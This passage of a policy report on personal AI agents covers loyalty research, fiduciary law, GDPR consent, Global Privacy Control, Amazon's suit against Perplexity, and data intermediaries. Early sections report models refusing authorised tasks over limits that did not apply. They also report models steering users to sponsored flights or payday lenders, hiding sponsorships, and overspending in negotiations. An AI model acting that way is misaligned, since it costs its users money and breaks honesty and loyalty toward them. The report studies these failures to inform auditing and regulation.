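Suppose the sponsored flight costs $700 more. That lowers U_user by 0.35 for a user with $2,000 but by only 0.0035 for a user with $200,000, so an assistant that gives some weight to its users' welfare will protect the poorer user more. Most models did respond to users' wealth, and less consistently to the commission, but most of the harm came from their high baseline rate of recommending the sponsored flight. Since the two flights were otherwise comparable, the cheaper one was better for the wealthy user too.

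In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Every model sometimes mentioned the sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, though they did not misstate any facts about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the models least likely to recommend the sponsored flight in the first experiment, failed to disclose the sponsorship in almost every case.

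Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated these experiments on 12 models, including ten open-weight models that the original study had not tested. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. People could save this request as a standing instruction, but it helps only if they read the table, and they may not if the agent books overnight.

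Maier and colleagues also told the models to promote payday lenders, then had a user describe money troubles. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 95.8% of trials. A table comparing the loans would not help much if the user should not take out any of them.

In all these tests, the researchers instructed the agent to favour sponsors. The results show that a company could make an agent favour sponsors over its users by adding a sentence or two that the users never see, but they don't show that any personal agent on sale works this way.

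### Bargaining against a stronger agent

Even a loyal agent can get its user a bad deal if the other side has a better agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had language models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Different models got significantly different results for the people they represented. Some buying agents also exceeded their budgets or accepted unreasonable prices.

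Suppose a seller would accept $300 for a used camera and the buyer would pay up to $400. Their agents are negotiating over how to divide the $100 difference. If the buyer's agent settles at $380 instead of $350, the buyer pays $30 more, even though no one cheated. The buyer probably won't notice, because $380 is still within their limit.

The most a buyer will pay is private data, and it is more valuable to the seller than the buyer's phone number. An agent that has read its user's bank statements could reveal roughly what they can afford, either directly or by conceding too quickly in a negotiation. A preference check can stop the agent from stating the buyer's limit, but it can't make the agent a better negotiator, and people who pay for stronger models would keep an advantage under any rule about data.

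### A legal duty of loyalty

Since users can't see most of these conflicts, many lawyers want the law to impose duties on whoever provides the agent. The World Economic Forum task force listed four for data intermediaries:

- do no harm to others;
- act prudently towards the person who has entrusted something to you;
- have no conflicts of interest, which the task force called "thin" loyalty;
- promote that person's best interests, or "thick" loyalty.

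An assistant that favours a sponsor's flight breaches thin loyalty. The agents in *Et Tu, Brute?* did not obviously do this, because only the airlines gained from their expensive recommendations, and the airlines had paid nothing. A law that prohibited only conflicts of interest would not cover an agent that ignores the word "cheapest" in a user's request; that would require a duty of prudence or thick loyalty.

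Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, set out the best-known version of the idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Balkin argued that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers, because they know a great deal about their users, their users know little about them, and they invite people to trust them. Balkin would therefore make these companies "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than a doctor's. In an article in *The Atlantic* the same year, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave an example that resembles the choices a personal agent makes all day. They argued that a map service should not send a driver past a pancake restaurant in return for $20 from the restaurant.

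Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Directors of a typical large American technology company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes its money from targeted advertising, it earns more when people stay longer and reveal more. A strong duty of loyalty to users would require it to give up much of that income, and a weak one would change little. Khan and Pozen also rejected the comparison with doctors, who don't earn their living by selling advertisers access to their patients. They feared that the flattering title of fiduciary would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as limiting the companies' size or changing how they make money.

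Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, so if a statute created duties to users, those duties would come first and shareholders would have no right to complain. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that in health care and finance, duties to patients and clients already exist alongside duties to shareholders and sometimes override them.

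These replies seem to settle the legal question but not the practical one, because a company would still have a daily reason to interpret its duty to users as narrowly as possible, and users would seldom notice. The problem is less serious when a company earns its money from subscriptions rather than advertising, because it then has less to gain from disloyalty. Some companies earn money from both.

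In the 2022 Stanford HAI article on data intermediaries, King proposed a more structural remedy, a law requiring large companies to hand over people's personal data to a trusted third party. This would partly address Khan and Pozen's concern, because the company with the conflict of interest would no longer hold the data. But a personal agent would still need to use much of the data.

### Who would owe the duty

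Existing law on human agents doesn't settle the matter. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, so the software can't owe anybody a duty. It also has no assets to pay damages with. Courts are unlikely to impose the duty on the companies by themselves, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want Congress to impose it on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting with health care and finance, and only for tasks that a user has delegated. The companies would have four obligations:

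1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee.
2. Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

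The obligation on data is close to the strict default that Kochar and colleagues favour. It applies to the agent's own maker, the company that a preference check is least able to monitor. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare the obligation to the rule that lawyers may not trade shares on what they learn from a client, even if the client loses nothing.

They think disclosure alone would not be enough, since it has much the same weaknesses as a privacy notice. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and prohibit them from letting an agent benefit them "to the detriment of the user". In August it was still a discussion draft.

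Companies could also accept such duties voluntarily. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None accepted a duty of loyalty, and they generally left users to bear the risk of relying on the product. Paying for a better plan did not change this. But companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firms' confidential agents, because the firms could otherwise lose the legal privilege that protects their clients' documents. Greenwood concludes that the consumer terms reflect a choice by the industry, and that a company selling agents could promise specific duties by contract even if the maker of the underlying model does not.

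One industry objection to regulation is that nobody understands the models well enough to guarantee their loyalty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that this would be an argument against selling the agents, not against regulating them. That reply goes slightly too far, since nobody can guarantee a human adviser's loyalty either. The law requires human advisers to avoid conflicts of interest and take care, and companies could meet a similar standard for software they don't fully understand.

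### Attempts to build loyal agents

Greenwood's work is part of Loyal Agents, a project of Stanford and the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes the project's aim as agents that are "loyal by design", meaning they act transparently, securely and in the consumer's best interests. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* gives the example of a booking agent that resists hidden kickbacks.

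Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa, which have these conflicts of interest, all sent people to the project's second workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*. Their participation helps if they adopt the results, but attending doesn't commit them to doing so.

Greenwood wrote a sample contract that sets out an agent's duties, a file in which users state their spending limits and preferences, and a test of whether an agent follows both. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, passed 33 of the test's 40 scenarios about consumers and all seven about businesses. It also passed every check for conflicts of interest, but these applied to only three scenarios, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would behave when a seller offers it money.

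The model sometimes refused to do things the user had authorised, citing limits that did not apply. An agent that refuses too much also serves its user poorly, for example by declining to give an airline a traveller's phone number.

### How anyone would notice

Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users can't see a breach of loyalty and usually lose only a small amount, so few would sue. Someone who pays $336 for a flight doesn't see what the agent would have recommended to a person with a different bank balance.

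An auditor could find out by copying the design of *Et Tu, Brute?*:

1. Create pairs of test users who differ in one respect, such as wealth.
2. Have them make the same request, with the same options and prices.
3. Compare the recommendations with those of an agent that knows nothing about the user.
4. Hide one kind of data at a time to find out which one the agent is using.

The auditor would test for commercial conflicts by varying who pays. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so that a model's bias toward a particular airline could not be mistaken for the effect of sponsorship.

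The same method would work for data requests, which none of these experiments covered. The auditor would send the agent identical requests from companies that do and don't pay its maker, and measure:

D = P(approve | recipient pays) − P(approve | recipient does not pay)

A loyal agent should have a D of about zero, unless the user has said that payment matters. Suppose the agent approves 85% of requests from paying companies and 80% from others. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 900 requests of each kind. Automated test accounts could generate them quickly. A person whose agent handles 40 requests a week, half from paying companies, would need 45 weeks to collect that many, and the two kinds of requests would have to be alike in every way except payment.

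The audit would have to cover the products people use. Priyanshu and colleagues tested models with tools they built themselves, so their results don't show how dots or Muse would behave with OpenAI's or Meta's own instructions. Auditors would also have to repeat their tests, because companies update models without renaming them. Maier and colleagues think such an update is the simplest explanation for why GPT-4o recommended sponsored flights less often in their tests than in the original ones.

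They also found that a test can easily go wrong. In their first attempt, the model that judged the answers ran out of room to write its verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% when it should have been around 65%. A regulator relying on that number would have cleared a disloyal assistant. An auditor whose findings could lead to a fine should therefore publish the code as well as the method, and would need the agent's maker to disclose which companies pay it.

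## Must online services accept an agent's answer, and do they?

A service may ignore an agent's refusal, treat its approval as legally worthless, or block it from the site, even when the agent is loyal and judges the request correctly. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground before it uses personal data, so the most important legal question in Europe is whether an agent's "yes" counts as consent. American privacy laws more often let a company use data until the person objects, so in the United States it matters more whether the company must obey an automated "no".

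### What the GDPR requires of consent

Many of an agent's approvals don't have to count as consent, because the GDPR has a separate legal ground for data that a company needs to carry out a contract with the person. A booking service can rely on that ground when the traveller's agent gives it a phone number for flight cancellation alerts. The service would normally need consent for extras, such as passing the booking record to advertisers.

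The GDPR sets four conditions for valid consent:

- **Freely given.** The person has a real choice. A service that won't sell a flight unless the passenger accepts unrelated advertising will struggle to show this.
- **Specific.** The person agrees to particular purposes, and can accept one and refuse another.
- **Informed.** The person knows at least who will use the data and for what.
- **Unambiguous.** The person makes a statement or takes some other clear action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count.

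The company must also be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Whether consent is freely given depends mostly on the service, since a service that forces a bargain on people also forces it on their agents. The other conditions for consent depend on what the person and the agent told each other, for example when a hotel wants to text a traveller offers for future stays.

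In the simplest case, the agent describes the hotel's request, the traveller says yes, and the agent ticks the box. This consent should be valid, because the traveller made the choice and the software only delivered it, much as a browser delivers a click. But the agent's description has to be accurate. If the form also mentioned the hotel's partner companies and the agent left them out, the traveller did not give informed consent to texts from those companies. The hotel also has trouble proving consent, because it sees the same tick whether the traveller or the agent decided. The matching records that MyTerms requires would help with that proof.

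In the second case, the traveller gave pre-consent by telling the agent months earlier that any hotel may text them offers. The purpose is fairly specific, but the traveller did not know which hotels would use the number, so it is doubtful that the consent was informed. A rule that named one hotel chain would be more likely to count as valid consent. Consent to "Services may personalise my experience" would probably be neither informed nor specific. Pre-consent is therefore legally safest when it resembles a list of individual decisions, but such a list saves the traveller less time.

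In the third case, the agent notices that the traveller accepted offers from two airlines, infers that they would like the hotel's offers too, and ticks the box. The traveller has said and done nothing about the hotel. Installing the agent was a clear action, but far too general to count as agreement to these texts.

| What the agent does | Specific? | Informed? | Unambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|
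| Passes on a choice about this hotel | Yes | Yes, if its description is accurate | Yes |
| Applies "any hotel may text me offers" | Probably | Doubtful, as the traveller did not know which hotels | Probably |
| Infers the choice from past decisions | No | No | No |

The GDPR has no general rule on whether adults may consent through a representative, so the courts may have to settle this. A supporter of trusted agents could point out that people already let human representatives sign contracts for them. But the GDPR defines consent in terms of the person's own wishes, so an approval that the agent guessed is hard to defend. It is even harder to defend for sensitive data such as a food allergy, where a company relying on consent needs it to be explicit.

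An invalid approval is also a legal problem for the company that relies on it. If a traveller never consented to a hotel's text messages, the hotel has no legal ground for sending them, even if it believed the traveller's agent. A careful hotel might insist on evidence that a human saw the question, which would bring back the consent screens that the agent was supposed to replace.

### Why refusing is easier to automate

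A refusal does not have to be specific or informed. If a company relies on consent and the person has not given it, the company can't use the data. Someone can say no to all online advertising without understanding how it works, and an agent can refuse by leaving the consent box empty.

Some companies rely instead on "legitimate interests", a ground that lets them use data without consent if the person's interests don't outweigh their own. If the person objects, the company must stop using the data for direct marketing, but it may continue for other purposes if it can show compelling reasons. The GDPR lets people object to online services "by automated means using technical specifications", but it has no such wording about consent.

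The traveller's "never for advertising" therefore works as a general rule, but "always fine for advertising" would not. This asymmetry suits preference checks quite well, because a wrong disclosure usually does more harm than a wrong refusal. It fits less well with the World Economic Forum task force's hope that agents would lead people to share more.

However, the GDPR does not set a technical specification for objections, so an agent may send a clear message that the company's website cannot read. The European Commission tried to solve this problem for browsers.

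### The rise and fall of Article 88b

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, on November 19, 2025. Its Article 88a would have moved the rules on cookies into the GDPR, and its Article 88b would have required websites to honour choices that browsers send as machine-readable signals (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The makers of large browsers would have had four years to offer these signals (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). People could then have set a choice once instead of answering a banner on every site.

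The privacy group noyb, led by Max Schrems, supported Article 88b. It estimates that only 3% to 10% of people want companies to track them online, while misleading banners get up to 90% to agree. As a campaign group, noyb may have picked the most striking figures, but even if 30% of people wanted tracking, a 90% acceptance rate would mean that at least two in three people who accepted didn't want it.

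The European consumer organisation BEUC wrote to EU governments in June 2026 to defend the article. BEUC's *Consumer concerns on Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that a signal changes only the format of a person's choice, not the legal basis or the person's rights. BEUC also wanted the law to define the signal's format and ensure that people could make informed, specific and granular choices. It evidently thought a single on/off switch would not be enough for valid consent.

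Sixteen industry associations had asked lawmakers in February to reconsider the article. Their joint statement, IAB Europe's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), objects that a central setting separates the choice from the service requesting the data, so a website could no longer explain that personalised advertising pays for its free articles. The associations argued that this would undermine the GDPR's requirement for specific and informed consent. They also expected central tools to give a few companies more market power and to hurt publishers that can't afford to serve people who refuse.

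The argument about context is a good one against automated approval, and is much the same as the objection to pre-consent. It is weak against automated refusal, because someone who never wants to be tracked doesn't need to know each website's reasons. noyb adds that the Commission's version still allowed consent for a single website and purpose, and exempted media outlets altogether.

The worry about market power is harder to assess. According to noyb, Google lobbied against Article 88b with a paper predicting that online advertising would come to a standstill. Google makes the Chrome browser, so it might have gained power from a central signal, but it also earns most of its money from advertising. The worry also applies to personal agents, because a company that makes an agent and sells advertising could choose default settings that favor its advertising business.

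The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, removed Article 88b from its draft of June 18, 2026. noyb says that Germany, France and Poland had asked for this. The governments' ambassadors failed to agree on the whole package on October 7, but adopted a negotiating mandate on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rijo reports that the mandate removes both Article 88a and Article 88b.

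Under the mandate, cookie banners would remain, but Cornelißen explains that people would be able to refuse with one click, and a website would then have to wait four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months. Someone who refuses tracking on 100 websites that they use all year could therefore see about 300 banners a year, instead of 200 under the Commission's proposal. An agent could refuse all 300 for them, provided it can access the websites.

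The mandate also lists six purposes for which websites would not need consent to use cookies, including counting their own visitors anonymously and measuring ads chosen only to match the page being viewed. Websites would no longer ask a person who rejects all analytics about those visitor counts, so the person's agent would have no request to refuse.

Other parts of the mandate would make automated objections more useful. Cornelißen reports that companies could use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the ground of legitimate interests, while people would keep the right to object. Anyone who objected to AI training in general would have to tell each company separately. An agent could do this well, but without something like Article 88b, companies would not have to recognise any common signal.

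None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and expects to do so in February 2027, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. By early October its members had proposed more than 1,500 amendments. Of the two members in charge of the file, Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda".

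Parliament could still put Article 88b back into its version, but would then have to persuade the Council to accept it. Even the Council's milder rules on banners would probably not apply before 2029. Negotiations will start in 2027 at the earliest, and the rules belong to a directive, which each country must turn into national law. The Council's mandate gives governments 24 months to do this after the rules enter into force.

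### The legal force of Global Privacy Control

California already requires companies to obey an automated refusal. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives people the right to stop a business from selling or sharing their data, and its regulations let them do this through a browser signal called Global Privacy Control (GPC). Kochar and colleagues add that every browser will have to include GPC from 2027. Browsers will only have to offer the setting, so users will still have to turn it on.

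GPC avoids most of the difficulties with consent because people can use it only to refuse. A Californian who turns it on does not have to know which companies would have bought their data.

Officials have enforced the rule. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, including that it had ignored GPC signals. The attorneys general of Colorado and Connecticut have also brought actions over GPC, according to Kochar and colleagues.

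Kochar and colleagues describe compliance with GPC as "improving steadily, albeit slowly". One of them, Sebastian Zimmeck, helped create the signal, so they had little reason to play down its success.

Compliance is also difficult to measure from outside. A researcher can visit a website with the signal on and off, then compare the privacy flags that the site sends to its advertising partners. But the flag shows only that the site has passed on the refusal, and the partners could still ignore it. The researcher also has to work out which websites the law covers, because the CCPA exempts many small businesses, and a site that sells no data has no sales to stop.

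The duty for 2027 applies to browsers, and lawyers may dispute whether it covers the software that a personal agent uses to open web pages on a company's servers. Websites often estimate a visitor's location from their network address, and apply Californian rules only to visitors who seem to be in California. If a traveller in San Diego uses an agent that runs on a computer in another state, a website may treat the traveller as being outside California and ignore the signal. The agent could state its user's home state, but that would disclose something else about them.

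Companies also make exceptions to the choices they offer. Kochar and colleagues found that Google keeps all prompts and answers from its Gemini programming interface for 55 days to detect misuse. Someone who has turned off "Keep Activity" in Gemini but sends Google feedback also sends the last 24 hours of their chats. Some exceptions are reasonable, since a company has to investigate fraud. But an agent that records only that the company accepted a refusal, without recording the exceptions, would give its user too much confidence.

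### Whether a service can shut an agent out

A service can also avoid an agent's answers by refusing to deal with the agent. The most important dispute about this is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how the assistant works:

1. The user asks for a product, and the browser opens Amazon's website on the user's own computer.
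2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The assistant follows them in the browser, which alone communicates with Amazon.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

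Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered users' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that her order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals paused the order within days.

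If Chesney's reasoning had prevailed, a service could have used hacking law against the maker of any agent it had told to stay out, even if a person had given the agent permission to use their account.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on August 4. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation. The judges took this to mean a person or company, and they regarded the assistant as a tool. Since Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the judges concluded that the user accessed the store. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users of AI browsers criminals.

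On September 10, the court turned down Amazon's request to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith's view that the ban "would impair consumer choice".

Perplexity's victory is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Their reasoning depended on a browser that runs on the user's computer, whereas Meta's Muse runs in the cloud. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might treat an agent differently if it contacts a service's computers directly or acts with less direction from its user.

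The ruling also left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray cite a precedent that is discouraging for Perplexity. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled in favor of the data company hiQ Labs, finding that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken its contract with LinkedIn, partly by using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

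According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the website, which would keep them out of a customer's account. In an excerpt published by ConductAtlas, the terms also require agents to answer truthfully when tested on whether they are human, and forbid them from getting around any blocks.

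On September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI agent, after Meta declined its request to remove the store from Muse. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. On September 21 Amazon filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity. The new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

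### Security against the right to choose a tool

Amazon argues that a business should be able to decide which other companies sell on its behalf. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants. Amazon also complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, scrapes data from accounts, and appears to capture and store customers' login details.

Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it can use them from secure storage without seeing them. The two companies' statements don't necessarily conflict. Meta could be storing a customer's password even though the model that runs Muse never reads it, and a thief who broke into the storage could use that password.

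Screenshots raise a separate privacy problem. A page in someone's Amazon account might show their address and past orders, including gifts for other people. When Comet sends a screenshot of that page to Perplexity, a second company gets the information. The user has allowed this in general, but probably without thinking about each page.

Perplexity attributes the dispute to advertising, accusing Amazon of caring more about showing ads and steering purchases than about letting people buy things efficiently, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. Amazon had also launched its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and begun testing its "Buy for Me" agent. Amazon disputes the accusation and told the court that it feared a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw.

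One of Amazon's complaints about Muse partly supports Perplexity's case. Constantin reports that Amazon objects that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages, so people see products that don't reflect their history. Someone who doesn't want a shop to use their history to choose what they see therefore has a reason to send an agent.

Perplexity also claims that people have a right "to choose whatever AI they want", as its spokesperson told Country News (*Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). It compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant does far more than display a page, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. Several civil liberties groups and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported Perplexity in court.

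The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, sees good arguments on both sides. Website owners need the power to keep out attackers, but they tend to claim more of it than they need. If courts enforce every restriction in a website's terms, people could get into legal trouble through ordinary browsing, because few check whether a site allows the tool they are using. Goldman also asks what Amazon could do to users, now that the court has identified them as the ones who access the store.

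Amazon's case for making agents identify themselves seems much stronger than its case for excluding them. A shop that can recognise an agent can limit the damage if criminals hijack it, and has a record of who placed an order. Identification does little harm to an honest user, unless the shop responds with higher prices or worse service. These concerns don't explain why a shop should exclude an agent that identifies itself and handles passwords safely. Amazon may come to accept some agents anyway. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that it was "having conversations" with possible partners.

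### What each outcome would mean for preference checks

If Amazon loses on contract law as well, people could send an agent like Comet to any shop where they have an account, even if the shop objects to how the agent answers its requests. Agents that run in the cloud would remain in a weaker legal position, which would give companies a reason to run agents on people's own computers. Users could then more easily check what an agent does with their data, although this benefit is limited if the agent sends screenshots elsewhere, as Comet does.

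If Amazon wins, services could exclude agents through their terms of service. Amazon's customers would then have to answer its data requests themselves or use its own assistant, which has a conflict of interest. A small hotel might still accept agents because it needs the bookings they bring. Preference checks would therefore continue mainly at businesses with the least power over their customers.

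The companies could also settle on licensed access, in which a service admits agents whose makers sign an agreement with it. They already have technical channels for this. Of the 22 companies that Kochar and colleagues examined, 16 use the Model Context Protocol in their own products and five use Agent2Agent. An agreement could require the service to record and obey each user's refusals. But a large shop could demand the user's purchase history as a condition of access, and the agent's maker might accept to avoid losing access to the shop. The user should at least be able to see such terms, which could override a stated preference before the agent checks anything.

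Giving agents a right to use online services would not oblige those services to follow the preferences the agents send. If Comet won the right to buy a kettle on Amazon for someone who objects to profiling, Amazon could still add the kettle to that person's profile unless a law prevented it. GPC gives agents no right to use a shopping site, but a business covered by the CCPA must obey the signal. A Californian whom Amazon stops from shopping through an agent can still send it from an ordinary browser.

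## How intermediaries acting for people have fared

Several governments wrote rules for data intermediaries before Muse or dots existed. India published its first rules in 2016, California has let people send privacy requests through an agent since 2020, and the European Union has regulated intermediaries since 2023. Nearly all of these intermediaries pass on decisions that a person has already made. Their record shows whether people use an intermediary, whether companies cooperate with it, and whether it can earn enough to keep operating.

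### Europe's registered services

The EU's Data Governance Act covers "data intermediation services", which connect people or companies that have data with others who want to use it. The Act's text, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* reproduces, requires a provider to notify a national authority before it starts, after which it may operate throughout the EU. The European Commission describes the main conditions on its public register:

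- The provider must keep the service legally separate from its other business.
- It may charge a fee, but may not use the data for its own profit, for example by selling it or building a product from it.
- It may not set its prices according to whether a customer uses its other services.
- It may use the data it acquires only to improve the intermediation service.

The Act also requires providers that help people exercise their data rights to act in those people's best interest. This resembles the duty of loyalty that some lawyers want for AI agents, but the Act describes it mostly as a duty to advise. Before people consent, the provider should tell them clearly how a company intends to use their data. It could warn the traveller that a hotel wants a phone number for marketing, and the traveller would then decide whether to share it.

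The Commission had expected between 100 and 150 of these services. PONT Data&Privacy's *DGA in practice* (2025) counted 24 in July 2025, and the register listed 33 by May 2026. France had 12 and the Netherlands had 10, while 19 of the 27 member states had none.

Many of the 33 services seem to serve organisations rather than individuals, judging by names such as Space Data Marketplace and Real Data 4 Real Estate. A few are closer to a personal agent. For example, Yivi, a Dutch app, lets people prove a single fact about themselves, such as being over 18, without showing a whole identity document. The register doesn't give user numbers for any of the services.

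In a November 2025 paper, European Commission staff gave several reasons for the low numbers. Many governments were slow to name an authority for providers to notify, and six still hadn't done so. Few people knew such services existed. Providers also complained that the limits on combining and analysing data made it hard to earn money. At a meeting of the EU's advisory board on data, half of respondents called the requirement for a separate legal entity especially burdensome.

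The staff's cost estimates suggest that the separate entity is not the main problem. They put a service's fixed costs at about €250,000 a year, including up to €40,000 for the separate entity. To cover them, a service with 10,000 users would need €25 a year from each user, or €21 without the separate entity. With a million users, it would need 25 cents from each. The staff call these figures indicative, but cutting the price to €21 probably wouldn't attract many more customers to a service that can't find them at €25.

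### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act and move its rules into the Data Act. Under the Commission's proposal, a provider could choose whether to register and would no longer need a separate legal entity. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that only registered providers could call themselves "recognised in the Union" and use the official logo.

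The Commission's staff conceded that this could weaken oversight and reduce people's trust, though they expected little harm while the market is so small. That is reasonable for 33 obscure services. It is less reassuring if large technology companies start offering agents that manage data permissions, because a company could then run such an agent alongside an advertising business and simply not register. (The present Act may not cover most personal agents either, since it regulates services set up to arrange data sharing, and an agent that books hotels shares data only as a side effect.)

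Some members of the European Parliament want stricter rules than the Commission does. A draft opinion by the Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI, 2026) proposed stronger registration and supervision, and more safeguards on secondary uses of data. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that the two committees in charge of the file also added rules on intermediaries to their joint draft in June. The present Act still applies.

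### India's account aggregators

The most heavily used system is India's network of account aggregators, companies that pass a person's financial records from one institution to another with that person's consent. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published the first rules in September 2016, and the network began operating in 2021.

Suppose the traveller lives in India and applies for a loan. The process, under the rules that the Reserve Bank of India (2025) reissued in November 2025, goes roughly like this:

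1. The lender asks an account aggregator for certain records, such as six months of bank statements.
2. The aggregator shows the traveller the request. If the traveller agrees, it creates a "consent artefact", a signed electronic record of what they agreed to.
3. The traveller's bank checks that the consent is valid, that the dates and use match, and that the aggregator is genuine. It then signs the records and sends them in real time.
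4. The aggregator confirms the lender's identity and passes the records on.

The consent artefact is close to the written data-use request that a preference check needs. It names the customer, the kind of information, the purpose, the recipients and the date the consent expires. It also gives an address to notify each time someone uses the consent. The customer can withdraw all or part of the consent, and can look up every past consent and who received the data.

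The recipient may use or disclose the records only as the artefact specifies. The artefact can express much more than Global Privacy Control can, though it still depends on the lender to obey it once the records arrive. Every recipient must be a company that one of India's financial regulators supervises, so hotels and advertising networks can't join, and a lender that misuses the records could get into trouble with its regulator.

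The aggregator is not allowed to run any other business, keep the customer's financial information or handle their passwords. According to Legal Wires, the records are encrypted and the aggregator never decrypts them. A thief who broke into an aggregator would therefore find much less than one who broke into an agent with access to somebody's mail.

This also limits what an aggregator could decide. It can see that a lender wants six months of statements, but not that the statements show monthly payments to a fertility clinic. It could check the request against a rule like "never more than three months of statements", but not against "nothing that reveals my health". A personal agent could apply both rules, but it would have to read the statements.

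### How many people use account aggregators

The latest figures, from Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026), show that by September 2026 aggregators had fulfilled 500 million consents and customers had linked more than 310 million accounts. One person can link several accounts, so the number of customers is smaller. *Account Aggregator Framework*, a page by the Department of Financial Services in India's finance ministry, lists 17 licensed aggregators.

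In the financial year ending March 2026, lenders used the system for 36.8 million loans worth 3.82 trillion rupees, or 8.4% of the value of lending to individuals and small businesses. Borrowers with no credit history took out 18.2% of the loans, which suggests that sharing bank records helps some people who would otherwise have little to show a lender.

Loans made up about 98% of the 37.6 million financial products and services that the system supported that year. So people mostly use an aggregator to borrow money rather than to manage their data. Someone who needs a loan and has no other quick way to prove their income may feel unable to refuse. The system records consent carefully, but the number of consents doesn't show how freely people gave them.

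Sahamati (2026) also reports about 1,972 million consents "raised" and 493 million fulfilled, so one request in four led to shared data. It doesn't break down the unfulfilled requests by cause. If people refused them, that would be good evidence that they use the system to protect themselves, but they may also have abandoned a loan application, run into a technical fault or received the same request twice.

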